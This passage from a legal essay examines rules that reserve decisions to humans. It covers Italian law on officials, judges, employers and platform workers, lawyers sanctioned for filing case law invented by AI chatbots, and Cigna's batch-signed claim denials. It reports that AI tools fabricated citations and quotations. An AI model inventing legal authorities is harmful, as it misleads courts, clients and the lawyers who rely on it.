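### Public officials

Article 14(2) uses the same words as Article 13, "instrumental" and "support", but does not require human work to predominate. It adds that the use of AI must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who remains solely responsible for the decisions and procedures in which an office used AI.

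The evidence should be better here than in medicine, because Article 14(1) requires public bodies to let the people concerned know how the AI works and to make its use traceable. If a town uses software to propose refusals of housing benefit, a proper record would show what the software proposed, what the official opened and changed, and how long the official spent. If the record shows that the official confirmed 200 refusals in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, an applicant has a good argument that nobody exercised the power Article 14 protects. Since 1990, Italian administrative law has also required officials to give written reasons, but software can write those too.

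Because the official is solely responsible, an office cannot tell an applicant that the system decided. This can also be unfair to the official, for much the same reason as with the captain of the *John S. McCain*. An official who must process 200 files a day is responsible for the decisions but has little power over them. Article 14 is better read as requiring that responsibility come with power, so a public body that sets such a quota itself breaches the article. The article does require public bodies to adopt technical, organisational and training measures for responsible use, although its last paragraph requires them to do so with their existing money and staff.

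### What the Council of State had already decided

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, dealt with automated decisions six years before Law 132. The cases arose from the 2015 school reform, under which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent far from home and complained that lower-ranked colleagues had got the places they wanted, and nobody could explain to them why.

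In judgment no. 2270 of April 2019, the court accepted automation in principle. It saw clear advantages for large, standardised procedures in which officials sort large amounts of data by fixed criteria. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, so people must be able to understand it and a judge must be able to review it in full. The ministry lost because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, which was itself enough to make the procedure unlawful.

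Under that judgment, people contributed mainly before the decision. Officials had to weigh the competing interests when they designed the algorithm, and to keep testing and updating it. The software could have no discretion, so its rules had to give a definite answer for every case.

Judgment no. 8472 of December 2019 went further in both directions. The court saw no reason to confine algorithms to decisions in which the law dictates the outcome, so an office could also use them where it has discretion. In return, the court set out three principles, which it drew from European and international law:

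- People affected must be able to know that an automated process exists and understand its logic. A supplier that sells software for the exercise of public power can't keep it secret on commercial grounds.
- The algorithm must not be the only basis of the decision. The court took this from Article 22 of the GDPR and required a human contribution able to check, validate or refute the automated result.
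- The algorithm must not discriminate, which means that the body using it has to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of error.

The court called the second principle "human in the loop", but by Baum and Laux's test a person on the loop could satisfy it, because someone may be able to refute a result without having to approve each one. In a ministry that places tens of thousands of teachers at once, no official could reconsider every placement, but a team could test the rule, check a sample and correct individual errors before the placements take effect.

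It is less clear whether such a team satisfies Article 14(2). A ministry would argue that the team decides, since it adopts the list, and that the algorithm only supports it. A teacher could reply that the court had already allowed more than support, so parliament must have chosen the word "support" to narrow the permission. The ministry's argument is probably stronger when the ranking is mechanical, because looking at each file adds little. The teacher's is stronger if the software scores something like the quality of a teaching plan.

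Under the 2019 judgments, an administrative court can annul a decision if nobody can explain how the software reached it, even if the applicant can't prove that the result was wrong. Law 132 doesn't mention this remedy.

### Judges

Article 15 is the most detailed about which decisions are reserved for humans. The judge must assess the facts and evidence as well as make the ruling, so a judge can't accept a machine's finding that a witness lied and then personally apply the law to it. AI may help run the court, under rules set by the justice ministry. Until the AI Act fully applies, the ministry must also authorise any use or trial of AI in the ordinary courts. A judge in one of those courts who consults a public chatbot about a case may therefore break this rule, even if the judge alone decides the case.

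The difficult uses fall between administration and judgment. Suppose a fraud case has 40,000 pages of documents, and authorised software selects 200 for the judge to read. Even if the judge assesses those pages carefully, the software has already excluded the other 39,800 as irrelevant, and deciding relevance is part of assessing the evidence. The parties provide some protection, because each side has a strong interest in pointing out pages the software missed. Patients and benefit claimants seldom have anyone to look for such omissions on their behalf.

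The traditional evidence that a judge decided a case is the written judgment. Italy's constitution requires reasons for every judicial decision, and for a long time it was hard to write convincing ones without thinking about the case. A language model can now produce them for either outcome in a minute. The remaining evidence is more indirect, such as whether the judgment answers the arguments that the lawyers made at the hearing, or whether the judge's questions there reappear in the reasoning. Deliberations are secret, so the parties can't ask the judges how they used the software in them. So Article 15, which protects the most of the three, is probably also the hardest to check. A party can appeal against wrong reasoning without mentioning AI. But if the reasoning is right, the party would have to persuade a higher court that a correct judgment is defective because of how the judge reached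 it, and the article doesn't provide for that.

### The employment rule in Decree 179

Article 11, on work, requires employers to tell workers about their use of AI and to respect dignity and equality. Ingrao and Marinelli point out that its three short paragraphs have to connect the AI Act with all of Italian employment law. Article 11 doesn't reserve any decision to a person, but Decree 179 does. Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026), which relays an article from the newspaper Linkiesta, sums up the final decree as a rule that AI can't decide whom to hire, discipline or dismiss.

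Article 41 of the Italian government's June 2026 draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, says that an employer using AI must ensure that its decisions to begin, change or end an employment relationship, or to discipline a worker, are not based solely on automated processing. The draft goes beyond that familiar test by reserving the final decision "in every case" to a natural person who exercises "effective and autonomous" power.

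The power must be both effective, meaning the person can change the result, and autonomous, meaning nobody else dictates how to use it. A human resources manager who needs head office's permission each time to reject the software's proposals may have some effective power, but it isn't autonomous. Another manager may formally have complete freedom but have 400 proposals to sign in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The draft requires a person who "exercises" the power, so on that wording merely having it isn't enough, and rubber-stamping would be a breach.

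The draft also lets workers obtain, on request and through a human being, intelligible reasons for a decision, including how far AI influenced it, if at all, and the main parameters considered. This is much more useful than the notice clients receive under Article 13, which only has to describe the systems used. If the employer answers that a manager decided and the software only advised, the worker can ask what the manager looked at. An employer that cannot show this will find it hard to defend its answer in court.

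A dismissal that breaks the rule is void. Under Italian law, workers whose dismissal was merely unjustified often get only money, but those whose dismissal is void are entitled to their job back, with pay for the time in between (at least five months' worth). A worker who doesn't want to return can take another fifteen months' pay instead. The dismissal is void even if the worker deserved it. If software dismissed a cashier for stealing and the cashier did steal, the employer would have to take the cashier back, but could probably repeat the dismissal with a person making the decision.

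#### From the draft to the decree

According to ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), the government gave the draft preliminary approval on 10 June. It sent the draft to parliament on 3 July as *Atto del Governo n. 421* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), in which the employment rule had become Article 40. The article on professional fees moved three places between that version and the final decree, so the employment rule has probably been renumbered again.

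The data protection authority, Garante privacy, reviewed the July version in its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) and suggested extending the ban to evaluations that could have significant effects on the employment relationship. The suggestion addresses a weakness in the ban. For example, software might rank a salesperson last for six months running without anyone changing the contract. A manager might then sincerely consider the six rankings and dismiss the salesperson. The manager would have full power over the final decision, but everything the manager knew would come from automated evaluations. The authority made its favourable opinion conditional on four other points but included this one only as an observation, which made it easier for the government to ignore.

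The decree in force may give workers a broader remedy than the draft did. The draft made only dismissals void, whereas NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* (2026) describes the decree as making "sanctions" based on unlawful AI use void. If the headline is exact, the decree also protects workers fined or suspended through unlawful AI use, but "sanctions" could be loose wording for dismissals. The change may matter less than it seems, because the Civil Code already generally makes acts that breach mandatory rules void, and a worker could try that argument against a suspension. By the same account, the decree keeps the worker's right to ask how much AI weighed in the decision.

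The draft gives rejected job applicants the least protection, even though hiring is where employers have the most to gain from letting software reject people without a person reviewing them. The ban covers hiring, but a rejected applicant has no dismissal to undo, and the right to an explanation belongs to "the worker", which may not include someone who was never hired.

The employment rule has a stronger basis in EU law than Article 13, because the AI Act expressly lets member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. An employer would therefore struggle to argue that Italy had no right to restrict that use.

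### Platform workers

A separate decree on platform work, Legislative Decree 208 of 2026, took effect on 2 December, as L'Italiano's *Rider, stop ai licenziamenti decisi dagli algoritmi* (2026) reports. According to NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l’algoritmo* (2026), Article 9(7) of the decree allows algorithms to assist, but only a person may limit or close a worker's account.

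The July draft quoted in Radiocor's *Lavoro* was stricter than the general employment rule. It required that any decision to restrict, suspend or end the working relationship, or to impose an equivalent disadvantage, be made "exclusively" by a human being. Any decision that broke this rule would be void. For automated decisions affecting the contract or working conditions, workers could demand a written explanation within 15 days.

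This rule will probably change daily practice more than the one for ordinary employers. Few Italian companies let software send dismissal letters unaided, but a delivery platform can easily block a courier at two in the morning because a face check failed. Under the draft, a person would have to make that decision, even at that hour. The platform may object that a delay lets impostors keep working. The courier can reply that a wrongful block stops their pay at once, and that an appeal the following week doesn't recover the nights of work they missed.

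### Does failed oversight help a claimant in court?

Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, in force since 30 September, covers harm caused by AI. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the decree presumes that a breach caused the damage. Injured people can also access the system's technical documents, sue in a court near their home and claim directly against the insurer.

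A presumption of this kind could make a great difference when oversight fails. Suppose a hospital lets an untrained clerk supervise a high-risk triage system, the system underrates a patient's symptoms, and the patient suffers lasting harm. Normally the patient would have to prove that a competent supervisor would have noticed the mistake, which is hard because competent supervisors miss things too. With the presumption, the hospital has to prove that the harm would have happened even with a competent supervisor. The patient must still prove the breach and the damage.

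A failure of oversight triggers the presumption only if it counts as a relevant breach, and there is good reason to think it does, at least for high-risk systems. Article 24 of Law 132 required the government to write rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk classes and the duties attached to them, which include human oversight. The criminal half of the decree also adds Article 437-bis to the penal code. It sets a prison term of one to five years for those who fail to adopt the required technical safety or human oversight measures for a high-risk system, if this endangers life or safety. It would be odd for the same decree to treat missing oversight as a possible crime but not as a breach in a civil case.

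The presumption probably has limits. If the hospital appointed a trained doctor with enough time, and the doctor approved the triage without looking, the hospital may have met its duty to organise oversight. The patient would then have to sue over the doctor's carelessness under the ordinary rules. A breach of Article 7, 13 or 14 of Law 132 is also less likely to trigger the presumption, because those articles set national rules, not duties under the AI Act.

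By contrast, Decree 160 could fill part of the gap for rejected job applicants. The AI Act classes systems for selecting candidates as high-risk. Once the oversight duties for such systems apply, an applicant rejected by unsupervised software might be able to claim compensation for the lost chance without proving that a human recruiter would have chosen differently.

### Reserved decisions and support-only rules in court

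The employment rule should be much easier to enforce than Article 13. A dismissal happens on a known date and somebody signs it, so a court can ask that person what they read and whether they could have refused. Under Article 13, there is no comparable event for a court to examine. Unlike a client who received good advice, a dismissed worker also has a reason to sue, a right to the relevant information and much to gain by winning.

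Giving people a remedy seems to matter more than reserving the decision to a human. Articles 7 and 15 reserve decisions as firmly as the employment rule does, but a patient with the right diagnosis or a party with the right judgment gains almost nothing by showing that a machine made the decision. Parliament could have attached a remedy to the support-only rule, for example by letting clients reclaim the fee if the professional can't show which points they worked out personally. Clients would then have had a reason to ask, and the courts would have had to say what prevalence means.

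However, employers will adapt to the rule. It is most effective against companies that put no person in the process, but they can comply cheaply by appointing a manager to decide. A worker then has to show that the manager had no real power, while the company controls the records of how the manager made decisions. A careful employer will keep notes of each decision, and software can draft those too, so the worker's best evidence may come from the manager's other decisions. One confirmed dismissal shows very little, but a manager who confirmed all of the software's last 300 proposals will have trouble showing that the decisions were "autonomous".

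## Lawyers who filed case law invented by AI

In June 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked to see the cases, the lawyer responsible had ChatGPT summarise them and filed the summaries too.

Two years later, two similar cases reached the English High Court. *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with both and explains in detail what lawyers must check before they sign a document.

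### The Ayinde judgment

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness claim. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, signed grounds of claim that cited five cases that don't exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" councils to provide housing during a review, when the word in the Act is "may".

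The council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find the cases. The law centre that had instructed Forey asked her repeatedly for copies. A month later she sent the law centre a draft reply in which she called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre, told his paralegal to change "I" to "we" and send it. A judge then ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

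Forey's explanation kept changing. According to the first judge, she said she kept a box of photocopied cases and had dragged the reference from a list of them. She later said she had never kept paper copies and had deleted the list on a senior colleague's advice. She denied using AI for research, but said she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. Amadigwe said that his centre, an overstretched charity, never checked barristers' citations, and that it hadn't occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that don't exist.

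In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. His side cited 45 authorities, of which 18 didn't exist, and many of the others didn't support the argument. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on it without checking. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The High Court took this as a sign that Hussain hadn't known the citations were false, since a deliberate attempt to deceive her was bound to fail.

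The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which the court compared to relying on a trainee's work or an internet search.

What the lawyer knew affects how serious the breach is. Filing false material is contempt of court only if the lawyer knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The court saw two possible explanations for Forey's conduct, and thought she met that threshold on either one. She had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and lied about it in a signed statement. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and others might have failed to train her. It referred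 Forey, Amadigwe and Hussain to their regulators.

No court established whether Forey used AI. The judges didn't need to know, because she had signed a document citing cases that don't exist. She argued that the legal principles were sound and only the citations were wrong. The court said this missed the point. Her argument was also inaccurate, because the document misstated the Housing Act.

### Why Italian courts disagreed

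Italian judges have ruled less consistently. Most have relied on Article 96 of the code of civil procedure, which lets a court penalise a losing party who litigated in bad faith or with gross negligence. The table draws on Ogriseg (2025), in *Utilizzo di sistemi e modelli di Intelligenza Artificiale per finalità generali*, and on *Intelligenza Artificiale Trasparenza e Deontologia Forense*, training slides from the Turin bar (Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino).

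| Court | What the lawyer filed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Florence, March 2025 | Invented judgments in a trademark and copyright dispute | No sanction |
| Turin, September 2025 | A challenge to social security debts, marked as drafted with AI, with irrelevant and non-existent authorities | €500 |
| Latina, September 2025 | Template claims full of irrelevant citations | €500 |
| Lombardy administrative court, October 2025 | Irrelevant or unknown judgments, in a case about a pupil who had to repeat a year | Referral to the Milan bar |
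| Siracusa, February 2026 | Four invented quotations from the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court | €14,103 to the opponent, €2,000 to a state fund |

The Florence court concluded that the party hadn't abused the court process. The invented judgments only added support to a defence that was already coherent. The lawyer said that an assistant had found them with ChatGPT without telling him, and the opponent hadn't proved any loss. In Turin, the claim was hopeless because the claimant had received notice of all the debts long before. Ogriseg points out that the court could have reached the same decision if no one had used AI.

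The Latina judge had no proof of AI use but inferred it from the poor quality of the filings and the lawyer's handling of the case, which included ignoring several invitations to come to court and explain. Article 96 punishes abusive litigation and has no special rule for false citations, which helps explain why a party whose lawyer cited invented judgments paid nothing, while a party whose lawyer cited irrelevant ones was penalised. Basso and Carli (2026), in *Difesa Giudiziale e Intelligenza Artificiale Generativa*, report that courts in Rome and Prato refused in autumn 2025 to penalise a party merely because its lawyer had drafted with AI.

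By 2026 it was harder to plead ignorance, and the Florence lawyer's explanation would probably not have worked in Siracusa. The judge there looked for the four quotations in the Court of Cassation's database and found none of them. The judge ruled out a database fault and a typing error, and thought fraud unlikely because no lawyer would risk a career for so little, which left unchecked AI output as the remaining cause. The court held that AI's tendency to invent sources was by then so well known that failing to check was gross negligence.

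Accounts differ on who had to pay in Turin. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2025) says the court sanctioned the lawyer, while Ogriseg says it sanctioned the party. Ogriseg's version fits Article 96 better, since that article applies to the losing party. If Ogriseg is right, the client paid for a failure the lawyer should have prevented, and would have to sue the lawyer to get the money back.

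The Lombardy court avoided this problem by treating the lawyer's conduct as a breach of the duty of loyalty and honesty, and sending its judgment to the lawyer's bar association. It also gave the clearest Italian statement that whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whether that person, a colleague or an AI tool wrote it.

### Article 13 in the courts

The support-only rule in Article 13 of Law 132 took effect in October 2025, after the Florence, Turin and Latina rulings. A court in Ferrara came close to applying it in March 2026. A man whose brother had died in a motorway crash wanted the court to appoint an expert to examine the motorway operator's responsibility. His documents included a "conversation with ChatGPT" that showed the answer but not the question.

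The Tribunale di Ferrara (2026) treated the conversation as if it didn't exist. It also remarked that the man's written authority to his lawyer showed no sign of the notice about AI that Article 13 requires, but this had no consequences. The man lost for other reasons and had to pay ordinary costs of €1,780. The court didn't consider whether the lawyer's intellectual work had prevailed over the machine's.

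Basso and Carli doubt that Article 13 adds anything, since the courts already hold the signer responsible. The accountants' code of conduct goes further than the statute. According to the Turin bar's slides, the November 2025 revision repeats the rule that the result must come mainly from a human, and adds penalties. An accountant who lets AI replace professional work, or fails to verify sources and data, risks suspension for up to six months. Failing to tell the client about AI can lead to a three-month suspension. Disciplinary panels will probably use the verification rule most, because it is much easier to prove that a source was false than that human work didn't prevail.

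### How many cases, and what sanctions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal data company Vaquill reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the American entries concern people representing themselves. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

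These figures can't show how often lawyers file invented cases. They leave out fakes that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Lawyers may have become more careless, or they may just be using AI more while opponents check more often.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September 2026, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. Even a senior Crown prosecutor has cited an imaginary precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

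Most financial penalties are small. Vaquill puts the median for American lawyers at $3,000 in cases where the database records an amount. The largest is $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and imposed what was probably the harsher penalty, a six-month suspension from practising before it.

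In both cases, the lawyers' reaction made things worse. In *Couvrette*, they deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were meant to support, and the court called this a coverup. In *Lnu*, the court said the lawyers might have received a lighter sanction if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

### A rule about the result

Courts could punish these lawyers without any new law on AI, because lawyers already had duties to be competent, to supervise and answer for their staff's work, and to be candid with the court. These duties make the lawyer a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since a represented party's filing normally goes to the judge only after a lawyer has approved it.

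The duties regulate what lawyers file with the court and leave them largely free to decide how to produce it. Nothing in the Ayinde judgment would forbid a lawyer from filing a brief written entirely by AI after checking every authority in it. In Italy, the same lawyer might breach Article 13 because AI did most of the work.

The American Bar Association took a similar approach in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. In a passage quoted by Vaquill, the opinion says that the amount of checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", and it sets no minimum. It does require managers to set clear policies on AI, and it prohibits lawyers from leaving tasks that need professional judgement, such as advising a client, to AI alone. This prohibition resembles Italy's rule, but it does not involve comparing how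 much work the human and the machine did.

Newer guidance is firmer about checking. The European bars' guide of October 2025 says that lawyers must always verify AI output before using it, according to Santinon's *Policy, orientamenti, obiettivi dell’Avvocatura nella rivoluzione tecnologica della professione* (2026). The guide also warns that a system which readily agrees with its user can undermine a lawyer's independence. Florida has amended its court rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers arguably promised this already by signing their filings, but having to state it may prompt some of them to check.

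A rule about results is much easier to enforce than one about how much of the work was human. Haringey's solicitor looked for five cases and couldn't find them, and he didn't need to see Forey's computer or know how she worked. He had good reason to look because his client was being sued. A rule about results also doesn't need rewriting each time AI systems take on more of the work.

### Did these lawyers have control?

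The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the human closest to it, even if that person had little control. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The captain of the *John S. McCain*, whom the Navy charged after the collision, is an example.

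Most of the lawyers here had time to check their citations, unlike an operator with seconds to react to a failing machine. At two minutes per case, Forey could have looked up her five cases in ten minutes, free of charge. Hussain could have looked up all 45 in an hour and a half, for a claim worth £89.4 million. Both could also have refused to file anything they hadn't checked, a choice the operator doesn't have.

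The argument applies better to some of the people around these lawyers. Amadigwe's paralegal sent the "cosmetic errors" email, so she appeared to be its author. The High Court cleared her completely, but only after seeing internal messages that had been confidential at the first hearing. In a 2023 Colorado case, a lawyer falsely blamed an intern for his invented citations. The Italian clients may be the clearest example, if Ogriseg is right that they had to pay, because they had even less control over the filings than an intern would.

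Some courts consider how much control each lawyer had. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

The companies that sell the tools are harder to hold liable. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer had used a research product from an established legal publisher, and the court warned that such products also carry the risk of invented case law. Basso and Carli suggest that a lawyer's responsibility might depend on the tool, since an expensive legal database seems more trustworthy than a free chatbot, and they leave open whether the tool's maker should share the liability. For now, the lawyer's side bears the whole loss because the lawyer signed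 the filing. That is fair to the extent that the lawyer failed to check it, but it gives the maker little reason to improve the product.

Elish's argument would apply much more strongly if firms set quotas for checking AI drafts. Suppose a junior lawyer had to sign twenty AI-drafted filings a day, each with ten citations. At two minutes per citation, just confirming that the cases exist would take six hours and forty minutes, leaving almost no time to read them. The junior would be responsible for every mistake, although the partners had chosen the software and the quota. The High Court seems to have had something like this in mind when it told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures, and warned that future hearings may examine whether they did.

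### What a citation check misses

Looking up a case shows that it exists, but a lawyer has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. Of the 45 authorities cited in Al-Haroun, 27 were real, and many of those were irrelevant or didn't contain the quoted words. Reading the 27 real cases at twenty minutes each would have taken nine hours. The duty to check includes this reading, but a lawyer in a hurry is likely to stop after the two-minute lookup.

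Some errors involve no citation. Forey would still have been wrong about the Housing Act if all five cases had been real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case of November 2026 in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks around invented quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists "arguments that quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes. A brief might concede a point that the client could have won, or leave out the best defence, and an opponent who would expose a fake case has no reason to mention either.

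The duty of competence also covers bad reasoning, but someone has to notice it first. The judge and the other side may notice it in court, but they don't check advice that stays in a client's files. Verdi, the lawyer in the earlier example who never opened the contract, could have cited ten real judgments and still given the wrong advice.

Software can now do part of the checking. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, offers an automated reference checker that looks for invented material, and Hicks describes free tools for comparing AI's work with court records. These tools should remove many of the fakes that now embarrass lawyers. They also let lawyers file a brief that has flawless citations but that no lawyer has thought about. Courts catch unread AI work mainly by finding fake citations, so that method would not detect such a brief.

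## American health care: denials signed in seconds and the laws that followed

Hardly anyone checks how a health insurer decided not to pay for a $350 blood test, whereas opposing lawyers have a reason to look up each other's citations. Many American states require one of the insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported on these reviews at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

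### How Cigna's system worked

Normally, an insurer's staff enter a claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, who is a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim can cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay for inexpensive tests without looking at them. In 2010 Cigna recruited Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings. His team designed a cheaper way to refuse claims, which the company named PXDX, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It worked as follows:

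1. Cigna listed tests and procedures along with the illnesses for which it would accept each one.
2. Software compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. Cigna says this let it approve correctly coded claims automatically.
3. If the two didn't match, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director in a batch.
4. The medical director signed the batch electronically without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.
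5. The patient got a letter, signed by the medical director, which explained that the treatment was not "medically necessary".

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, got one of these denial letters after a blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cheryl Dopke, the medical director who signed it, refused about 60,000 claims in one month. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it was justified, and Cigna paid.

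Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, which would leave 285,000 of 300,000 refusals standing whether or not they were right. After the investigation, the chair of a House of Representatives committee wrote to Cigna about its appeals. ProPublica reported that the letter used figures for a different kind of refusal, the denial of approval before treatment, where about 80 per cent of appeals succeeded. If PXDX appeals succeeded at the same rate, they would correct 12,000 refusals, or 4 per cent of the total. Patients who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so we can't infer from the success rate of appeals how many of the other refusals were wrong.

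### What a doctor can read in 1.2 seconds

A doctor who reads 200 words a minute can read four words in 1.2 seconds. The table shows what spending longer on each of 300,000 claims would have required, assuming a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Words the doctor could read | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 4 | 100 | 0.3 |
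| 30 seconds | 100 | 2,500 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 25,000 | 78 |
| 15 minutes | 3,000 | 75,000 | 234 |

The figures in the documents are fairly consistent. Dopke refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and 63,000 in two months, so three doctors could account for most of the total. At the average speed, Dopke's refusals would have taken 40 hours, or one working week out of about nine. The former doctor's estimate of 50 claims in 10 seconds is only 0.2 seconds per claim, perhaps because it covers just the clicking.

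Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. The table supports his point about hiring, but the cost looks manageable. In 2014 Cigna's staff estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, a five-minute review of each claim would cost about $17, so Cigna could have paid for the reviews and kept most of the saving.

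But five minutes would have helped only if the doctors had information to review. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them didn't even include the patient's gender. Consulting the records isn't always enough either. In van Terheyden's first appeal, the second doctor cited them and still reached a conclusion that the independent reviewer rejected.

PXDX compared two entries on a claim with a list, which doesn't require advanced AI, and Cigna has since denied that the system was AI. A modern language model could read the patient's whole record and would probably recommend fewer bad refusals, but a doctor who signed its recommendations in 1.2 seconds would contribute as little as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. Cigna's doctors were in the loop because a refusal needed their signature, but if ProPublica's account is right, they were rubber-stamping.

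### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect". In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company said the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests. It said that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna refuses the claim. Patients may pay nothing extra in many cases where their doctors have contracts with Cigna, but van Terheyden still faced a $350 bill.

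Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, but did not give another figure. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a refusal. No court has yet decided who is right.

The case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. At that stage the judge had to assume that most of what the patients alleged was true. Three of the six patients dropped out of the dispute over PXDX because Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims.

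Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and it argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the software. The judge disagreed, finding that the promise's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." The judge read a California statute that lets only licensed clinicians refuse treatment on medical grounds the same way, and remarked that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

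The patients lost their claim for benefits because, according to Cigna's summary, they couldn't point to anything in their plans that required it to pay. They can still ask the court to make Cigna change how it handles claims, because that part of the case concerns who decided, not whether the decisions were right. Such an order could enforce a rule that reserves a decision for humans, even where the people affected can't show that a better review would have led to payment.

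A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another patient from the case, leaving two. Only one of them, Samantha Dababneh, still has a claim under California law. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by 24 August, when the parties filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that the patients ask by 29 October for permission to represent everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. A parallel case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

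A lawsuit filed in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth, another large insurer, of using AI to refuse claims. According to the Georgetown Litigation Tracker, the two sides were still fighting over documents in early 2026. Courts can take years to examine even a quick refusal, partly because the insurer holds nearly all the evidence about how its doctors worked.

### What California requires beyond a signature

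Before California wrote any rule about AI, its law already let only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional refuse or modify treatment for reasons of medical necessity. The Cigna plaintiffs rely on that statute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, kept the rule and added duties about software.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's SB 1120, cited data that American health insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2 per cent of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that AI can mask bias "with the guise of mathematical neutrality".

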